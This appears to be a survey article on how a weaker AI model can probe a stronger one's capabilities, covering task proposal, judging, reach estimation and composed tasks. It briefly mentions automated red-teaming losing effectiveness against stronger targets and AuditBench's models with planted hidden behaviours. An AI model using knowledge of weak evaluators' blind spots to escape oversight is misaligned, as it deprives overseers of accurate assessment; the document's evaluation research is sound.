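# Helping a weaker model probe a stronger one with composed tasks, search, tools and mixed teams

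## What a probing model does and where its limits lie

In automated probing, one AI model, the prober, writes tests to find out what another model, the subject, can do. Other names for the prober in papers are scientist, setter, generator and investigator. Developers and outside evaluators have mostly relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that people write in advance. Benchmarks take expert time to write, newer models soon answer nearly all the questions correctly, and the questions cover only the abilities their writers thought to ask about. A prober can write thousands of tests tailored to one subject for a few hundred dollars.

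Probing is easiest when the prober is stronger than the subject. Evaluators often don't have a stronger prober, because a newly built model may be better than every model available to test it. A weaker prober may never think of tests that would challenge the subject, and when it does, it may mark the answers wrongly. A prober's ceiling is the limit that its own abilities place on what it can discover about the subject.

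### How the loop works

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) built a system in which the prober repeats one cycle thousands of times without human help. The cycle starts from an archive of earlier tests, which the researchers seeded with trivial tasks such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. The prober sees one earlier test in full and summaries of some others, then has to propose a new test that is interestingly different.

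The probing model proposes a task family, which is a short Python program with three functions. One holds the data for two concrete tasks, another turns the data into instructions for the subject, and the last scores the answer as 1 or 0. If a task has a single right answer, the scoring function can check for it directly. For a short story or a legal argument, the function has the answer judged by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. A program that checks an answer by execution, calculation or formal proof is called a hard verifier, while a language model that checks an answer is called a soft verifier.

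The prober then has up to five rounds to improve its draft. It sees how the subject did, looks for bugs, unclear wording and instructions that give the answer away, and can adjust the difficulty. Next, the system checks whether the test is new. It finds the five most similar tests in the archive by comparing numerical representations of their descriptions, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one differs enough to keep. The subject attempts each task five times, reasoning in writing before it answers, and the pass mark is 60%. The system records the result in the archive as a capability or a failure.

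In the main run, GPT-4o was both prober and subject. Over 5,000 cycles, costing about $450, it produced 1,330 tests that passed the novelty filter. A clustering program sorted them into 25 groups, ranging from logic puzzles and debugging to recipes and contract drafting. About one proposal in five was still new at the end. Under automatic grading, GPT-4o passed every test in the legal group but only 54.8% of those in advanced mathematics. It also failed some surprisingly simple tests. When told to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

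Lu and colleagues paid crowd workers with experience of language models to check the tasks. The workers judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. Their verdicts on the subject's answers matched the automatic ones with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the system's passes that the workers confirmed with the share of the workers' passes that the system also gave. Agreement fell on tasks that the workers rated very difficult. The score measures agreement with the workers, not correctness, and the workers' own verdicts on the hardest tasks are doubtful too because they had only two minutes per task.

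No run used a clearly weaker model to probe a stronger one. GPT-4o also probed Llama3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, and in a third run Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet probed GPT-4o. Evidence about a capability gap therefore has to come from studies of the prober's separate jobs. The prober has to propose a task, mark the answer, draw out the subject's best effort, and interpret the result, and it can be adequate at one of these jobs but very poor at another.

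### Proposing a task

Weak probers mostly write tests that are too easy. In *Ask-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving a prober two other models to tell apart. The prober puts four trial questions to both, reads summaries of their answers, and then writes a final mathematics question that exactly one of them should get right. Having two models matters because a prober facing only one could always write a trivial or impossible question. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five probers, succeeded in 44.9% of 1,900 sessions, compared with 27.2% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The worse the prober, the larger the share of questions that both models solved. When the researchers replaced a pair of weak models with a pair of strong ones, the less capable probers wrote questions that were little or no harder.

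*MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which models set mathematics problems for each other, gives some idea of why. Weak problem setters fall back on textbook templates that test only execution, while strong ones hide the structure that a solver has to find. Making a problem look difficult does not make it harder to solve. Of 19 solvers, 17 solved a topology problem by GPT-5.2 that was full of advanced mathematics, but only 11 solved the same model's two-sentence question about counting colourings of a twelve-sided polygon.

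Setting good problems also appears to take more ability than solving them. Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, had 18 models duel with puzzles written as short programs. Better solvers tended to be better setters, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but models solved puzzles far more often than they stumped their opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, solved 69.5% of its opponents' valid puzzles and stumped them in 1.8% of its own turns. GPT-4o solved 20.8% and stumped opponents 0.1% of the time. *League of LLMs* (2025) found no such link between the two skills among eight models on programming tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, was a strong solver, but its questions were among the easiest. Eight models in one domain is weak evidence against the link found in the larger tournament. Both studies still show that a good solver can be a poor setter.

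In the duels, a setter loses the round unless it supplies a working solution to its own puzzle. The tournament therefore measures only how well a setter invents puzzles it can solve, while a weak prober may also need to pose puzzles beyond its own ability.

### Marking the answer

A prober without an answer key has to judge the subject's response on its merits. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's work in this way. Mistakes became harder to catch as the model being judged became stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models reason consistently from an early mistake, so their wrong answers lack the contradictions that reveal weak models' errors.

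On hard problems, judges make a different error and reject correct answers. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, but their own solution is often wrong. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved this mistake. This is a problem for a weak prober, because the most interesting answers a stronger model can give are correct ones that the prober would not have reached.

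A bigger judge helps only partly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B caught weak models' errors well but accepted too many wrong answers from strong models, much as a small Llama judge did with weak and strong models alike. Having the judge commit to its own solution first does not help the weakest judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which used programming problems, this step helped every judge that could solve the task but hurt the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which could not.

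Both kinds of error appear in the GPT-4o run. As the crowd workers' difficulty ratings rose, the automatic pass rate hardly changed, while the pass rate based on the workers' own verdicts fell steeply. The judge marked two correct answers wrong, the volume of a truncated cone (490π/3) and the roots of a quadratic equation. One of the highlighted successes also looks wrong. GPT-4o had to describe a solid from three views, and its answer, a pyramid, was passed and cited as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. On a natural reading, the front view is 7 units tall and the side view is 5, so no solid fits. The answer also gives the height from base to apex as 3 but the total height as 5.

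Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) worked out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* how much a weak judge can contribute in principle. Suppose an evaluator grades a subject on yes-or-no questions, using a weaker model's answers as the key. If the subject is right wherever the weaker model is right, and on some further questions too, each of those further correct answers disagrees with the key and counts as an error, so the most accurate of several such subjects gets the lowest score.

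Mixing in some true marks removes the bias, but using the judge only modestly reduces the number of true marks needed. Let ρ be the correlation between the true marks and the judge's marks. With unlimited judge marks, each true mark is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) true marks used alone. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the subject is right, then ρ² cannot exceed ½ and the factor cannot exceed 2, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many true marks as without the judge. Dorner and colleagues allow one exception, when judging is substantially easier than doing the task.

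A trusted answer key can help a weaker model judge answers more accurately. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 fast decision models as judges. When given a reference answer, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on one judging benchmark, statistically level with Claude Opus, a far stronger model. The benefit depended on there being one correct answer. On instruction-following items, which many different responses can satisfy, one judge's accuracy with a reference dropped to 28%. For mathematics and code, a program can supply the answer key. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reuses the GPT-4o loop's prompt and adds a rule that the scoring code must compute the right answer.

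### Drawing out the best effort and interpreting the result

A subject may fail a test that it could have passed under better conditions. The loop of Lu and colleagues does little about this. It prompts the subject to write out its reasoning before answering, allows five tries, and cuts each response off at 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The subject has no tools and no second turn, and only the text after the word "Answer:" counts. A failure shows only how the subject performed under these conditions. A prober that cannot think of a better prompt, or that does not notice a formatting slip, will record the failure as a limit of the subject and so underestimate its abilities. Probing is also harder when the subject resists. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found across more than 600 pairs of models that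 automated adversarial testing becomes less effective once the target is more capable than the tester.

After the results are scored, someone has to pick out the ones that matter, and Lu and colleagues could not automate this step. Crowd workers called about 37% of the outcomes surprising, too many to serve as a filter. When the model guessed which outcomes people would find surprising, it included trivial successes and left out failures that the researchers thought striking, so the researchers chose the highlights by hand.

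Even the choice of highlighted examples shows how easily a reader can misjudge a result. One success in the appendix is labeled a variant of Einstein's riddle, but it has the same clues as the zebra puzzle, which magazines and websites have reprinted for decades. GPT-4o may have remembered the solution. A weak interpreter is therefore a separate limit on probing, because the decisive result can be archived and correctly marked without anyone knowing what it means.

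The methods for strengthening a prober mostly help with one or two of these jobs. Some methods use a scaffold, the fixed program around a model that splits up its work, calls helper models and returns results.

| Job | What a weak prober gets wrong | Augmentations that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Tests are too easy or follow familiar templates | Composed tasks, which join two or more simpler tasks or skills; search with feedback from the subject's results; a pool of different probers with merged findings |
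| Marking | Correct answers fail, and fluent wrong ones pass | Hard verifiers; human experts |
| Drawing out best effort | The subject fails tests it could pass | Investigation tools and helper models in a scaffold; human experts |
| Interpreting | Important results go unnoticed or misread | Investigation tools and helper models in a scaffold; human experts |

### Failures, capabilities and beyond-prober findings

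A finding is a checked result about the subject. It is a failure if the subject reliably fails and a capability if it reliably succeeds. A weak prober's chance of finding a failure is very different from its chance of finding a capability.

The prober can find a failure using only a test whose answer it can get right itself. For example, a pocket calculator can do the sum that GPT-4o got wrong. Capable models still have odd gaps, so a weak prober that writes enough simple tests can find some of them by chance. The main danger is a false alarm, where the subject's answer is right and the answer key is wrong.

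Capabilities that the prober shares are also easy to confirm, but confirming them reveals little about the limits of the subject's abilities. To learn about those limits, an evaluator needs a beyond-prober finding, which is a verified success by the subject on a task that the prober cannot solve itself. The prober must be able to trust the answer even though it cannot solve the task. The GPT-4o run could not have produced such a finding even in principle, because GPT-4o was both prober and subject, so any task the subject solved was one the prober could also solve.

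Pratt and colleagues argue that ordinary automated benchmarks can only test models weaker than the one that generated them, because the generator has to produce the answer as well as the question. This follows if the generator gets its answers by solving the questions, but not when inventing or checking a task takes less ability than solving it.

### When inventing or checking is easier than solving

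Some answers take much less computation to check than to find. The textbook example is factoring a large number into primes, which is laborious, while multiplying two proposed factors takes a moment. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this computational gap from an aesthetic one and a factual one. The aesthetic gap is that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, though there is no objective measure of whether the preference is right. The factual gap is that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. When they trained eight open models on invented facts, the models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it.

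In frontier mathematics, the evidence that checking is easier than solving is encouraging but modest. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions step by step, with human experts as the reference. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This shows only that the models did better than a checker that approves every step, since such a checker would agree with the experts on exactly the share of steps that were correct.

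Inventing a problem can be easy for a related reason, which is that a problem can be defined by a test of its solution. In the puzzle format that Henniger and Poesia used, a problem is a function that returns "true" for a correct solution, and it need not reveal how to find one. Their example is the Collatz rule, which halves an even number, and triples an odd one and adds one. A few lines of code can test whether a given number leads back to itself, and a model can write them without knowing how to find a new cycle. A prober can also build a puzzle around an answer it has already chosen, for instance by multiplying two primes and publishing only the product. Cryptographic and hashing puzzles, which suit this approach, were among the hardest in the tournament.

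The advantage disappears in several situations. If a task has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than judging an arbitrary one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of two networks that differ in structure. Anyone can make such a pair by adding a link to one of two identical networks, but deciding whether two large, similar-looking networks differ can take a lot of computation. Essays, designs and invented languages are even harder to judge, since no procedure settles whether they are right. A model can neither recall nor recognise facts that barely appeared in its training. Davidson and colleagues also found that after an answer changes, models may go on confirming the old one alongside the new.

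Inventing tasks is easy, but setting their difficulty is hard. Anyone can pose a problem that is too hard; Pratt and colleagues mention the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when they wrote. A beyond-prober finding needs a task above the prober's ability but within the subject's, and they argue that deliberately posing tasks in that range takes ability beyond it. A prober with a check it can trust can instead attempt each task itself, keep the ones it fails, and use the subject's successes to learn which of those were possible. This cruder method wastes many tests, and the subject's failures reveal little because some of the tasks may have no solution.

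## Measuring whether an augmentation widens discovery

An augmentation is anything evaluators add to a prober to strengthen it, such as a search procedure, a set of tools or a second model. Almost any augmentation that runs more cycles or calls more models will produce more findings. But the plain prober might have produced the same findings if the evaluators had spent the extra money on running it for longer, so a raw count cannot show whether the augmentation expanded what the prober can find.

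### Volume, reach and marginal gain

Volume is the number of findings a run produces, including those of a kind already found. If a prober confirms in 500 slightly different ways that the subject can add fractions, the run has a volume of 500 but only one kind of finding.

Reach is the set of distinct kinds of valid finding that a prober can ever produce. Evaluators can't observe it directly. If a kind never appears among 500 independent findings, they can say with 95% confidence only that it makes up less than about 0.6% of what the prober produces. In practice, they have to talk about reach within a budget. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), which models AI systems that generate candidates, check them and learn from the accepted ones, calls this "effective support", meaning whatever the generator has a non-negligible chance of producing with the compute available.

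Suppose evaluators have finished a plain run at budget B and have another B to spend. The marginal gain is the expected total number of kinds found if they add an augmented run, minus the expected total if they add another plain run. If the first run found 60 kinds, and the expected total is 66 after a second plain run and 80 after an augmented run, the marginal gain is 14. The comparison includes a second plain run because two runs of the same prober always differ a little by luck, so repeating the plain run would also turn up some new kinds.

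A positive marginal gain can still come from speed alone. Avestimehr and colleagues show that if a few kinds are common and the rest become rarer according to a power law, the budget needed to find D distinct kinds grows in proportion to D^α, for some α above 1. In the example, doubling the plain budget raised the count from 60 to 66, which makes α about 7.3. At that rate the plain prober would need about eight times B to reach 80 kinds, whereas the evaluators needed twice B. The augmentation would then greatly reduce the budget needed without widening the range of kinds that can be found. But if the plain prober has already found every kind it can, it won't reach 80 on any budget.

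### A fair comparison

A comparison that can separate these cases has six steps.

1. Set one budget for both arms, in money or tokens, and charge everything to it, including rejected drafts, helper models, judges and expert hours.
2. Give the control arm the compute that the augmentation would have used. The plain prober can spend it on more cycles or on longer reasoning before each proposal.
3. Count only valid findings. One checker, independent of both probers, marks both arms without knowing which arm a test came from.
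4. Merge duplicates, then sort the findings into kinds by a rule written down before the runs start.
5. Record the number of kinds at several points along the budget, and repeat both arms with fresh random seeds.
6. Report beyond-prober findings separately, since an augmentation can add many kinds of easy test without adding any of these.

The validity check has to become stricter as a run goes on and new valid proposals become rarer. Let M be the chance that a proposal is valid and new, and U the chance that it is invalid. Let r and δ be the shares of valid and invalid proposals that the checker accepts. Avestimehr and colleagues show that the invalid share of newly accepted items is roughly δU / (rM + δU). Suppose 30% of proposals are invalid, and the checker accepts 2% of those and 90% of the valid ones. When 5% of proposals are valid and new, about 12% of the additions are invalid. When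 only 0.5% are valid and new, the same checker produces additions that are about 57% invalid. An augmentation that seems to keep discovering things late in a run may therefore be accumulating invalid items that the checker wrongly accepted.

Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, built a benchmark that follows much of this procedure. They designed it to compare sets of candidate answers, but its central measure, Validated Task Coverage (VTC), corresponds to the number of kinds. A function τ discards invalid results from the k attempts y₁, …, yₖ and maps each valid one to an outcome. VTC is u(τ(y₁) ∪ … ∪ τ(yₖ)), where u counts the distinct outcomes or gives the fraction of a known list that they cover.

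If the attempts are independent, evaluators can draw the whole curve from one long run of K attempts. If an outcome appears in n of them, a random selection of k attempts contains it with probability 1 − C(K − n, k)/C(K, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing this over all outcomes gives the expected number of distinct outcomes for each smaller budget k. This method doesn't work for a prober that sees its earlier tests, because its attempts depend on one another, so evaluators have to use the counts from actual runs.

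The curve matters because the system that leads at one budget can trail at another. Le Bronnec and Yokota tested 24 configurations: four open models, each at three sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is), with and without extended reasoning. In four of the five domains, the configuration with the highest coverage after one attempt had lost the lead by the main budget of 5 to 20 attempts.

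The researchers also tested something close to an archive. The model saw its own earlier submissions, without being told whether they were correct, and had to produce something materially different. In the control arm, it made the same number of independent attempts. Across eight model settings, showing the history raised coverage by an average of 16.0% in molecule design and 8.3% in evidence search, and barely changed it in bug finding (0.7%). It lowered coverage by 7.9% in medical diagnosis and by 11.5% in software repair, where all eight settings did worse. Asking a prober to avoid repeating itself therefore needs testing like any other augmentation. The control was slightly too weak by the standard above, because prompts that include a history use more tokens and the researchers matched only the number of attempts.

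### Sorting findings into kinds

The hardest step is deciding when two findings are of the same kind. Lu and colleagues used a novelty filter based on text embeddings (numerical representations of text) and a model's judgement. About 20% of proposals still passed the filter after 5,000 generations, which they took as a sign that the run had not exhausted GPT-4o's capabilities.

That reading is open to doubt. The embeddings represent descriptions of the tests, so a familiar skill in an unfamiliar setting can pass as new. For example, scheduling trains and scheduling nurses may require the same reasoning. A new test can also pass as familiar, since "multiply two numbers" describes both a two-digit and a twelve-digit problem, and a model may manage only one of them. The filter runs before the subject attempts the test, so it cannot consider whether the result is valid or resembles earlier results.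 Because the prober is told to propose something different, a steady supply of different-looking proposals partly measures how well it follows instructions.

The clustering suggests a narrower range of tests in the same run. Its 25 groups hold about 53 tests each on average, and runs with other random seeds produced similar collections. A prober that keeps producing similar tests may have covered the subject thoroughly, or its own tendencies may be limiting it. Lu and colleagues' run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as prober suggests that GPT-4o's tendencies played a part, because Claude covered most of the areas GPT-4o did and also proposed many tests outside them. But the 25 groups depend on the embeddings, so they don't establish how many kinds of test there were.

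Le Bronnec and Yokota avoided embeddings and model judges by choosing tasks where a program can check whether an output is valid and a fixed rule can decide whether two outputs are the same. They then asked whether simpler measures of variation would have picked out the same configurations.

| Domain and number of tasks | Two valid results count as one outcome if they | Coverage shortfall of the five most varied configurations | How many of them were in the true top five |
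|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design (164) | share a core ring structure | 7.1% | 4 |
| Software repair (230) | modify the same set of functions | 25.0% | 0 |
| Bug finding (188) | expose the same class of faulty program | 3.2% | 3 |
| Medical diagnosis (302) | name the same concept in a medical vocabulary | 3.5% | 4 |
| Evidence search (739) | support the same part of an answer | 16.2% | 0 |

The shortfall from the single best configuration averages 11.0% across the domains. That figure somewhat overstates the harm, because even the true top five would fall a little short of the best one. The overlap is easier to interpret. Choosing by surface variation found 11 of the 25 top places, compared with 10 for choosing by the quality of a single answer and about five expected from choosing at random. Surface variation is some guide to useful coverage overall, but it was no help in two domains.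 In the experiment with histories, the number of distinct test inputs in bug finding fell by 32.6% on average, while the share of bugs exposed hardly changed.

These surface measures were mostly counts of distinct outputs, so the study does not test embeddings directly. Its rules for deciding whether two outcomes are the same are also rough, since two repairs to the same function can use quite different strategies and still count as one outcome. An evaluator who adopts such a rule gets a count that others can reproduce but misses some real differences.

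### Recovering behaviours planted in advance

Comparing two arms shows which found more, but not how much both missed. To measure that, evaluators can give the subject a known set of behaviours, hide the list from the prober, and score the fraction it finds. AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours trained into them, works this way.

The VTC benchmark's bug-finding domain is closely related, and it is the only part of the benchmark in which a model does a prober's job. Le Bronnec and Yokota collected incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests and grouped them by which stored tests they failed, which gave 6,422 classes of bug across 188 problems, with a median of 30 per problem. A model reads only the problem statement and writes up to five test inputs per attempt. An input is valid if the reference solutions agree on its output, and a valid input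 earns credit for each class of bug it exposes. In the control runs for the history experiment, five attempts exposed between 74% and 88% of the classes, depending on the model and its settings.

A known list gives the true number of behaviours to be found, which can't be determined from the prober's own findings. But such lists contain only bugs that existing tests already caught, as in the contest, or behaviours that somebody thought to plant. High recovery is therefore good evidence about behaviours like those on the list, but much weaker evidence about behaviours that would surprise everyone involved.

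### Swap tests

When a prober recovers little, evaluators need to know which of its four jobs limits it most. A swap test gives one job to a stronger component and leaves the other three unchanged. An expert or a stronger model can write the proposals, a trusted answer key can replace the prober's marking, an experienced engineer can set up the subject's prompts and tools, or a specialist can read the finished archive. The most limiting job is the one where the swap adds the most kinds. Stronger components may not exist for the newest subject, but evaluators can rehearse the test on an older subject with a deliberately weak prober.

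Some of the arithmetic here comes from Avestimehr and colleagues' analysis of human help. While repeats are rare, N proposals yield about N × r × M new discoveries, with r and M as defined earlier. Suppose a prober makes 1,000 proposals, 4% of them are valid and new, and its judge accepts half of those. It records 20 discoveries. A perfect judge would raise this to 40, and a proposer that reaches 12% would raise it to 60, so in this example the proposer limits discoveries more than the judge does. Making both changes would give 120, because their effects multiply.

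Single swaps can mislead when one job blocks the gains from improving another. If the prober's judge rejects nearly every correct answer it could not have reached itself, better proposals will add almost no beyond-prober findings until the judging also improves. Evaluators should therefore try pairs of swaps before concluding that a job does not matter. The formula has no terms for drawing out the subject's best effort or for interpreting results, so only experiments can measure those.

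When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the prober instead of GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 accepted tests in 46 clusters, roughly double GPT-4o's totals in the same number of generations. But the prober both proposes tests and decides which are new enough to keep, so some of the difference may come from Claude judging novelty more leniently. A cleaner comparison of proposers would use the same novelty filter for both and compare valid findings at equal cost.

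### Estimating how many kinds a run missed

Ecologists have long had to estimate how many species a survey missed, and their methods can also estimate how many kinds of finding were missed. Rare kinds are useful here because common ones are almost certain to turn up, and so reveal little about what is missing. Many kinds seen only once suggest that others were missed.

Take a run with n = 500 valid findings in 60 kinds, of which f₁ = 12 appeared once and f₂ = 8 appeared twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding is of a new kind is

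f₁ / n = 12 / 500 = 2.4%.

The reason is that if the 500 findings had arrived in a random order, the last one would have been of a new kind only if no other finding was of that kind. This is true of 12 of the 500, so the chance is 2.4% for each valid finding. If half of all tests yield no valid finding, the chance per test is 1.2%.

Chao1 estimates the total number of kinds, using the formula

60 + (499/500) × f₁² / (2f₂) = 60 + 0.998 × 144/16 ≈ 69.

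*Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* presents this as a lower bound, so the run has probably missed at least nine kinds. A bias-corrected version in *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), which gives a total of about 67. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* also derives a total from Good–Turing by dividing the observed kinds by the estimated coverage, 60 / 0.976, or about 61. This total is lower because the method assumes the missing kinds are about as common as the observed ones. Missing kinds are usually rarer, so more of them fit into the uncovered 2.4%.

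All of these figures depend heavily on a few rare findings. If the sorting rule failed to merge six findings with kinds already on the list, there would appear to be 66 kinds, 18 of them seen only once, and the Chao1 estimate would rise from 69 to 86. Invalid findings inflate the estimate in a similar way, because a one-off marking error tends to look like a kind seen once.

Small samples make the problem worse. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answered one question about oil producers 15 times. The answers fell into six groups, three of them with a single member, so Good–Turing puts the chance of a new answer at 20%. One singleton more or fewer would change that estimate by almost seven percentage points. The researchers assumed a true chance of 21%, spread over 21 unseen answers. The basic Chao1 formula,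 without the small-sample factor, gives a lower bound of only 2.25 unseen answers. The paper's own correction moves the Good–Turing estimate towards 50%, and moves it further when singletons dominate, but in this example it only raises the estimate from 20% to 20.4%.

An evaluator can check such a forecast by hiding part of the run. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) did this when estimating how many mathematical theorems various models could name. The researchers queried each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, verified the answers against reference sites and merged names that led to the same page. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals put GPT-4o ahead, at 1,189 to 1,064. Forecasts from part of the data closely matched the number of new theorems in the rest. But those checks extrapolated to at most three times the observed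 sample, while the published totals extrapolate to a hundred times, so the reversal is less secure than the forecasts that were checked.

The estimates also assume that findings are independent draws from an unchanging source. A prober that sees an archive of its earlier tests breaks this assumption. If it avoids repeating them, kinds that would normally recur appear only once, and the formulas overstate how much is left to find. Avestimehr and colleagues note that when a system changes as it learns, Good–Turing applied to the latest batch estimates what that batch missed, including things the system found long ago and invalid outputs it has yet to produce. For long runs, they recommend drawing a fresh batch and measuring more directly the share of proposals that are valid and absent from everything found so far.

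### Using the overlap between two probers

Capture–recapture starts from two searches instead of one. Suppose one prober finds 60 kinds, another finds 50, and 40 kinds appear on both lists. The second prober found 40 of the first one's 60 kinds, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all kinds, its 50 imply a total of

60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

The two lists together contain 70 kinds, so the estimate is that both probers missed five.

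This works only if each prober is no more likely to find a kind the other found than one the other missed. Probers trained on similar text will tend to propose the same tests, and even unrelated probers will both find the easy kinds. Suppose there are 100 kinds, and the two probers find 60 and 50 of them. If the probers were independent, their lists would share about 30 kinds. If similar training raises the overlap to 40, the formula gives a total of 75 instead of 100, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

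Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count disease cases from overlapping records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting the case elsewhere, which makes the sources positively dependent and the estimated total too low. The review recommends at least three sources, because dependence between two sources can't be detected from those two alone. With three probers, evaluators can check whether two of them overlap more among the kinds that the third found than among the kinds it missed. They would still not detect a blind spot that all three share.

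### Kinds the prober would never propose

Good–Turing, Chao1 and capture–recapture cannot account for kinds of capability that the probers would never test, however much data they collect. Suppose two subjects are identical except that one has 20 additional kinds of capability that the probers would never test. The counts f₁, f₂ and n would differ only by chance between the two subjects, and so would the overlap between two probers with the same blind spot. Any formula that uses only these counts would therefore give the same estimate for both subjects, apart from chance variation, even though their true totals differ by 20.

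Avestimehr and colleagues prove the corresponding result for discovery. If a system's updates never add to the set of things it can generate, it will never discover anything outside its initial set. Even the estimates for kinds inside that set depend on how the evaluator prompts and samples the model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, clearer instructions and a higher sampling temperature raised both the number of theorems that models named and the estimated total. The estimated total should have stayed the same if the formula had measured everything a model knew.

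The estimate of 69 kinds in the worked example therefore describes the prober's reach under one set of conditions, not an upper limit on the subject's abilities. It is still useful for comparison because it suggests how much more the control arm could have found. If an augmented run brings the total to 80, it has passed the plain prober's estimated 69, which is some evidence that the augmentation widened the prober's reach rather than only speeding up discovery. This evidence is only suggestive, because Chao1 is a lower bound and the plain prober's true reach may exceed 69. Stronger evidence would be a kind that appears repeatedly in the augmented arm and never in several long control runs.

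### What a finite set of tests can certify

Measuring a prober's reach well doesn't settle what each finding establishes about the subject. A prober records a capability after a few successes, but the claim usually covers many tasks that nobody ran. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, found that a limited number of queries can often support a claim about average performance across a family of tasks, but generally not a claim about every case.

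Random sampling is enough to estimate a model's average performance over one known distribution of tasks, regardless of how the model works internally. About 740 randomly drawn tasks will estimate a pass rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Certifying the pass rate in many environments at once, such as different user groups or subject areas, can require separate samples for each. With m unrelated environments and an allowed error of ε, the number of tests needed grows at least in proportion to m/ε².

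When environments overlap, the evaluator needs far fewer tests. The evaluator draws tasks from one mixture and, for each environment, gives more weight to results on tasks that are more common there than in the mixture. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests needed is at most of the order of (1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε², where m is the number of environments, δ is the permitted chance of error, and V measures how badly the best single mixture fits the worst-fitting environment. If each environment covers a different half of the same pool of tasks, a uniform draw from the pool gives every task a weight of 0 or 2, and V is at most 1. The number of tests then grows with the logarithm of the number of environments.

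These guarantees require a full description of the task family. A prober's archive is not a random sample from any stated family, so its pass rate can't be used to guarantee performance on tasks outside the archive. Lu and colleagues' loop makes only a few attempts per test, which is enough to flag a possible capability but not to establish one. An evaluator who wants a firmer claim can write a program that generates random tasks requiring the flagged skill and run several hundred of them.

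It is far harder to establish that the subject never fails than that it sometimes does, since one confirmed wrong answer refutes a claim of perfection. Wu and colleagues consider a model that is either perfect or wrong on one hidden block of consecutive inputs. The two possibilities look identical unless a query lands in the block. Adding two numbers of up to 30 binary digits, for example, has about 10¹⁸ possible inputs. If the hidden block contains a million of them, even 280 billion queries would have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting it. The faulty model can also be simple, because a small circuit can check whether an input lies between two values.

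An evaluator who knows something about how the subject works can get around the impossibility result. A parity function reports whether the number of ones among a chosen set of digits is odd, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that the subject computes some parity function, 20 random tests have only about a one-in-a-million chance of failing to detect that it is the wrong one. Evaluators have no such guarantee about the rule a language model follows, and Wu and colleagues expect the impossibility result to extend to language models.

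## Combining known skills into harder tasks

A prober that can write only easy tests can still produce hard ones by joining easy parts. Each part stays within the prober's ability, but the subject has to get every part right, usually in one response. Models have failed composed tasks written by much weaker models. Whether such tasks reveal anything new about the stronger models depends on how the prober joins the parts and what combined score its evaluators expected.

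### Three ways to join the parts

Chaining makes the answer to one problem an input to the next. *R-Horizon* (2025), a benchmark, builds such chains from existing mathematics, coding and web-search problems. In mathematics, a program starts with two problems whose answers are known whole numbers, and a model picks out a number needed to solve the second. Suppose the first answer is 7 and the needed number is 12. The program replaces the 12 with a variable v and adds the line "v is the first answer plus 5". A subject that solves the first problem recovers the original second problem, so the known answer still holds and the prober doesn't have to solve anything.

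Pairing means writing one question that needs two skills from distant areas, such as prime numbers and the perimeters of shapes. Because the question is new, somebody has to work out its answer. It must also require both skills together. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, includes a pairing only if a solver cannot get the answer by applying each skill separately.

Hiding starts with a question that already has an answer and places the pieces of that answer in a long context, among irrelevant material. The prober has the pieces and their locations, while the subject has to find them.

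### Building a chained problem link by link

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) describes CHASE, a system that chains mathematics problems and hides answers in documents and code. For mathematics, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extended school word problems by adding one problem at a time to the chain.

1. The model takes a solved problem and splits it into its facts and its question. Suppose the answer is that Jack has 4 pens.
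2. It writes a continuation that relies on this answer without stating it: Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now. The new question is how many pens Jill has, and the new answer is 3 × 4 = 12.
3. Two other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, solve the new link on its own. If either gets anything but 12, the system throws the link away and tries another.
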